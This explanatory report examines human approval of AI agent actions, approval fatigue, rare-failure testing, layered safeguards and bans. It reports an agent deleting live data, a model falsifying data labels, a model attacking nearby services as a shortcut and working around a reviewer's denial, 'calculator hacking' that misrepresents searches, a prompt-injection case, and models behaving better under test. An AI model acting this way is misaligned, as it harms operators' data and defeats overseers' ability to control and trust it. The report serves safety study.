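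Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work well for a bad edit, which the user can notice and reverse, but not for a single request that deletes a disk, because the deletion is finished by the time the user notices.

Attackers may learn to exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

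### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action.

Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

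These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 6 seriously harmful ones that were all flagged. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a production system might have kept manual approval on because a mistake could do serious damage, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The comparison agrees with the experiment but is much weaker evidence.

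### Why people approve harmful actions

Approval fatigue adds to the older problem of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI.

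*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias: following bad advice and overlooking problems that the system didn't flag. An approval system can cause both. A user may take the agent's request for approval as a sign that the action is sensible, and the absence of a request as a sign that nothing risky is happening.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. A command to delete the wrong database resembles a hidden defect, because it is valid and produces no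 error message before it runs.

Human approval may become less reliable as agents improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the "irony of automation", an idea from 1983, to AI agents. As a system handles more of the work, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. If one approval request in 10,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 100 a day, the developer sees a dangerous one about every 100 working days and gets almost no practice at recognizing them.

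Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they also focused on the path the agent took and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Showing the consequence

A reviewer can't make a good decision if the request leaves out the fact that makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

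Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Every volunteer decided whether to approve each of 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
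| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed the reviewer that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor, but it didn't label this a violation.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to reduce harmful approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the 95% range for the effect ran from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. It made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens.

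Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were too different to compare the rates directly, but the volunteers had good reason to stay alert because reviewing was their only job and about half the requests they saw were harmful.

Few people could keep up such detailed review at work. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who used the best of the four screens and performed as well as the volunteers would have a 76% chance of stopping the harmful request, but would spend more than nine hours on the 1,000 requests and refuse about 142 harmless ones. A detailed screen therefore makes most sense for a small number of important actions.

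The reviewer also needs a description of the consequence that doesn't come from the agent. The PocketOS agent treated the data it was deleting as test data, so its summary would have described the data that way too. Hossain and colleagues use a separate program that records what the agent does and what each file was made from. In tests, this program flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported that it lacked evidence for the other 6. A reviewer who comes to trust the program may be less likely to notice the violations it misses.

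The same program may be more useful if it blocks actions automatically, without asking anyone. When it did this, the number of runs with a harmful action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

### Asking less often

Approval fatigue is a reason for agents to ask about fewer actions. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's Auto-review cut the user's interruptions from 720 to 3.

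However, fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved every action. A model allowed 8 actions for the second group and asked about the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

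| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model flagged every unrequested action to the user, yet participants approved 46% of them. Filtering out harmless requests saved time but did not make people better at refusing the rest.

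People who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and then they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. In one case, the assistant asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Of the 29 people whose rules led to a prompt, 17 approved the deletion, compared with 12 of the 34 who reviewed every action by hand. Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't show why this happened. Writing the rules may have made participants feel already protected.

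Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. The simulated day was also too short to cause the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts, and nobody could lose real money or files. Still, the results suggest that an operator who wants to rule out an irreversible action should prohibit it outright rather than require approval, because people often approve when asked.

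Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI decides when to ask for human approval based on whether an action can be undone. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes its "action guards", in which a developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe" because a click can open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

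In a study with 12 users, people wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Half of them thought the agent shouldn't have to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. Several wanted an option besides approving or rejecting. One participant noticed that the agent was collecting aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether the guards prevented harm.

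The timing of an approval request also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. Checking at a few intermediate points took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The method chooses the points that are likely to save the most time, assuming that the user can find an error, correct it and redo the work. That assumption fails for an irreversible step, so the check has to come before the step, even if a later check would be more efficient.

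### A second reviewer and time to think

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to support reviewers, including adding a second reviewer for important actions and excluding reviewers who benefit from the approval. They don't test these ideas. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, two reviewers would catch about 25%. If each catches 76%, two would catch about 94%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both reviewers read the same request and each may rely on the other to be careful.

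Another proposal is to have people record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice. For example, before seeing an agent's request to delete a disk, an employee could enter the name of the disk that should be deleted. The system would then compare the two names and stop the deletion if they differed, even if the employee was tired.

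Giving reviewers more time may not help by itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on time pressure, which increased reliance on automation in some studies and reduced it in others. A delay before an irreversible action can still be useful because someone else may notice the mistake.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with its experiment if such changes are rare and users know what is at stake, since the testers did not work under those conditions.

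### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Act also requires overseers to keep in mind that they may come to trust the system's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

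Awareness is hard to maintain. In interviews before Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some people said they realized only afterwards that they had stopped checking an AI's work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when an agent's actions are irreversible, so the overseer has to be able to step in before the action runs.

In its 2026 guidance framework for agentic AI, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, asks organizations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit human oversight regularly. IMDA names automation bias as a growing concern. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework also covers limits on an agent's powers and access, technical controls, and user training, so an organization shouldn't rely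 on approval alone.

An organization could carry out such an audit by repeating Anthropic's experiment on its own reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to see whether people catch them, but warn that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance. Ten harmless imitations of dangerous commands, spread over several weeks, would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% of them from one who catches 5%.

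## How reliable must safeguards be, and can testing show it?

How reliable safeguards must be depends on how much harm one mistake can do and how many actions the agent takes. If a single mistake could ruin a company, an agent that makes a million tool calls needs a failure rate far below one in a million, and ordinary testing can't show that the rate is that low. An operator therefore also has to limit the damage one mistake can do and combine safeguards that fail for different reasons.

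### Low and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The system's average behavior matters instead, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, one decision can matter a great deal.

When stakes are low, developers can learn from mistakes as they appear and don't have to foresee them. If a coding agent starts writing confusing comments after an update, users complain, the developers retrain it, and little harm is done.

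Christiano states the goal for low-stakes situations as a limit on total losses. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Compared with a system that always decides well, the total loss should be at most a constant times

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose a bad decision wastes at most one minute of someone's work, $k$ is 100 and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the loss is at most 100,000 minutes, or an average of six seconds per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the maximum average loss falls to 0.6 seconds. The proofs cover only simple learning problems, but Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

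If one decision can destroy the only copy of a company's data, $\rho$ is as large as everything the company has, so the limit no longer rules out losing it all. Retraining may improve the next version of the agent but doesn't restore the data.

The same command can be low-stakes in one company and high-stakes in another. Deleting a disk wastes an afternoon if the hosting company holds deleted disks for 48 hours and someone checks them. Without a delay or a backup, it may destroy the business. Making actions reversible lowers the stakes and lets the operator learn from the agent's mistakes. But even when each action is low-stakes, many small changes that nobody understands can add up to serious damage.

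### How rare is rare enough?

If each action independently has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in $N$ actions is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With a risk of one in a million per action, this gives:

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

To keep the chance below 1% over a million actions, the risk per action has to be about one in 100 million.

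Suppose an agent passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. An agent with failure rate $p$ would do this with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this probability equals 0.05, so

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a risk is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests with no failures, and showing that it is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million. At ten cents per test, these would cost $300,000 and $30 million respectively. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would need over 50% more tests to show the same level of risk.

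In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received no flags at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same formula, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks. This limit assumes that the monitor would have caught every case. If it catches only a share $s$, the limit rises to $3/(sn)$, which is one in 9,000 for a monitor that catches half.

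The tests must also be independent. If the agent's success depends mainly on the scenario, running 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each shows little more than running each one once. The limit is then closer to one in 1,000, even though the developer ran three million tests.

### When tests differ from use

The $3/n$ rule applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet. A small change in wording can break this assumption. In a simulated research task that OpenAI describes, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Applying the rule to the second result alone would give a rate of at most one in 6,700, but the rate without the explanation was about one in 590.

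A test without failures is also evidence only about the situations it includes. OpenAI gave models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and placed vulnerable services nearby to see whether the models would attack those services as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that the test involved only two kinds of service, so the result is weak evidence of whether Astra would respect limits elsewhere.

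A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, said it could become *more* worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

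This concern is weaker for honest mistakes, such as taking a live database for a test copy, because the agent isn't hiding anything. But if the agent checks the database's name more carefully whenever it suspects a test, its test results will still make it look safer than it is.

### Searching for failures

Most random tests cover cases that the model handles easily. In **adversarial training**, people or programs look for inputs that make a model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They aimed for high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment.

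The researchers used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model added a sentence to a short story, and a classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one. In the first, contractors wrote examples of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

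Contractors took about twice as long on average to find a failure in the final classifier as in the original: 26 minutes rather than 13 with the tool, and 44 rather than 20 without it. But the training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. In a test with 2,447 injuries among 100,033 excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries and one intermediate version missed three, so even 100,000 labeled examples were too few to rank the four versions.

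The classifier missed so few injuries largely because it was very strict. It rejected any excerpt that it scored above about 0.2% for injury, which included about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. A coding agent can't as easily replace a quarter of its harmless commands.

Redwood Research later wrote that its first account of the project had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and obvious failures remained. A researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Redwood suspects that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. A current model would probably do much better on these stories,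 but a company that trains a gate on one team's attacks could have the same problem.

Redwood suggested training on the worst failures, retraining more often, and studying catastrophes that require skill. A model can avoid a skilled attack by not carrying it out, whereas the story classifier failed because it misunderstood what it read. Studying catastrophes that require skill suits research on deception or hacking, but it is less useful for an agent that deletes the wrong disk, because that agent, like the classifier, misunderstands its situation.

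### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model that responds safely to a prompt once might respond harmfully one time in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each prompt and use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast what will happen at a larger scale. If prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in $n$ prompts is

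$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula with a different risk for each prompt. Much of the total often comes from a few prompts at the top. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows the pattern

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-b}$$

where $c$ and $b$ are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts and extend the curve.

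For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is 0.01% and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 0.1%. The left side of the formula falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase, $Q(10{,}000)$ is about 0.6%, $Q(100{,}000)$ about 2% and $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$ about 5%. The developer can therefore expect some fairly dangerous prompts among a million, even if the small test produced no harmful response.

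In one test, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt in a set of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

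They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but choosing an answer is very different from running a command.

The method has two main limits. The researchers never tested it on more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled, and they assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts. To use it on agents, a developer could save many sessions just before a risky step and run each one hundreds of times with simulated tools. This could reveal a session in which the agent picks the wrong disk one time in 500, but not a danger in a kind of session that nobody had saved.

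### Simulating a release

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, takes its test cases from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off old conversations after a user's message and have the new model write the next response, which another model grades. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations the same way to check its forecasts. OpenAI's simulations of coding work with Sol and Astra used a version of this method.

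The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They looked at kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

The simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming no rate would change, partly because many rates hardly changed. The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers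 may be able to fix.

Simulated conversations looked like real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.12% of simulated conversations, 5.38% of real ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests. Coding sessions are harder to imitate. According to OpenAI, Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original sessions, though several models had produced those sessions.

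In Williams and colleagues' coding simulations, the model that simulates the tools can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. With these resources, its simulated sessions were mistaken for the real ones in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6% without them; a perfect imitation would score about 50%. A plausible response can still be wrong about a crucial fact, such as which disk holds live data.

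Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is only about 10%. They suggest including more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for this. If all the risk is in the 1% of sessions where the agent can delete live data, testing only those sessions reduces the number of clean tests needed from 30 million to 300,000. But this requires knowing which sessions are risky, and PocketOS would probably not have included its agent's routine task.

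### Do more layers help?

Operators can also combine several imperfect safeguards. If their failures are independent, their miss rates multiply. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous deletion once in 100,000 calls, a gate misses 10% of these attempts, and the backup fails 1% of the time. The chance of a permanent loss is then

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 0.1\times 0.01 = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

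Safeguards that fail independently would also need far fewer tests. If two such safeguards each fail on at most one in 1,000 dangerous actions, both would fail on the same action at most once in a million. An operator could test each one on about 3,000 dangerous actions planted in a safe copy of the system, instead of testing the pair on three million. But this is enough only if the failures are independent, which testing the safeguards separately doesn't show.

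Suppose each gate misses 10% of dangerous actions, and half of those misses are actions that no gate of this kind can recognize, such as a request that gives a disk's ID but not its contents.

| Number of gates | Combined miss rate if errors are independent | Combined miss rate with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

Adding more gates never brings the last column below 5%. Human reviewers may also miss what a gate misses. In Anthropic's experiment, they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

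A safeguard that doesn't depend on recognizing the danger is therefore more useful than another reviewer. A token without permission to delete disks protects the data even if the agent, the gate and the user all believe the disk holds test data. A backup under separate credentials does too, unlike PocketOS's visible backups.

OpenAI makes the related argument that people who misuse its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons must succeed at a chain of steps to cause severe harm, so a safeguard can stop them at any step. But an accidental deletion may need only one command. An operator can't count on stopping it at a later step, so most of the protection has to be in place before the command runs.

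### When should a gate block an action?

A gate can compare the expected loss from an action with the cost of stopping it. Let $p$ be the probability that the action causes a loss $L$, and let $C$ be the cost of the delay while someone reviews it. If the review always prevents the loss, the gate should block the action when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The table uses invented costs:

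| Action | Loss if it goes wrong | Cost of delay | Block if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a scratch file | $20 | $5 | 1 in 4 |
| Deleting a database with a good backup | $2,000 | $5 | 1 in 400 |
| Deleting a database without a backup | $500,000 | $5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Resetting that database during a costly outage | $500,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 50 |

A review that stops only a share $h$ of the harmful actions is worth less, and the condition becomes $hpL > C$. In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers caught 13.6%. At that rate, asking for approval to delete the database when there is no backup is worth $5 only if the risk is above about 1 in 13,600.

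The rule also gives the amount of testing needed before an action can run without review. After $n$ clean tests, the risk may still be as high as $3/n$. For the expected loss to be below the cost of delay even then, the operator needs

$$n > \frac{3L}{C}$$

This is 300,000 tests for the database without a backup and 1,200 for the one with a backup. A backup reduces the required testing by a factor of 250, so buying one is probably a better use of money than running the extra tests.

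The rule fails if nobody can put a limit on the loss. When $L$ is infinite, any risk above zero justifies a block, so the gate would have to block every action that could conceivably lead to disaster, including an ordinary web request.

A loss that is finite but hard to estimate can be almost as troublesome. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of losing $10, a 1% chance of losing $100, a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected loss. Someone who stops counting at a million dollars gets $6, and someone who stops at a trillion gets $12. If the delay costs $10, the first person allows the action and the second blocks it, even though they agree on every probability they both counted.

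### Should some actions be off limits?

An operator can avoid these estimates by banning certain actions outright. A ban is attractive when the possible loss is enormous, because no practical number of tests could show that the action is safe enough. It also leaves no approval request for a tired user to accept.

Another argument for a ban is that an action with a small expected loss can still be likely to ruin a company if it is repeated often enough. Suppose a company would lose $2 million and close if one of its agent's deletions went wrong, and the risk is one in a million per deletion. The expected loss is $2, so the rule allows each deletion if a review costs $5. Yet over a million deletions, the company has a 63% chance of closing. A defender of the rule could reply that $L$ should include the company's lost future earnings. That is right in principle, but it makes $L$ much harder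 to estimate.

A ban is hardest to justify for actions people need every day. An assistant that could never send an email or make a payment would be of little use. A person might also do the banned task by hand and make the same mistake.

Refusing to act can cause irreversible harm too. Suppose an agent discovers at 3 a.m. that a thief is using a stolen key. If canceling the key is permanent and the operator has banned all permanent changes, the agent has to let the theft continue until somebody wakes up.

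An agent may also try to get around a ban. OpenAI reports a test that started just after its Auto-review had denied an action. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get past the denial in 5% of runs. It usually retried something similar, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup. Astra never tried to get past the denial. Withholding the credentials needed for a banned action is therefore safer than relying on the agent to accept a refusal.

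A ban makes most sense for actions that could cause an enormous loss and that the agent rarely needs to take, such as deleting backups. For payments, a cap is usually better. If the bank limits the agent to $500 a day, the operator knows the maximum daily loss without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. No similar cap exists for an email containing patients' medical records, so an operator who can't accept that risk has to deny the agent access to the records.
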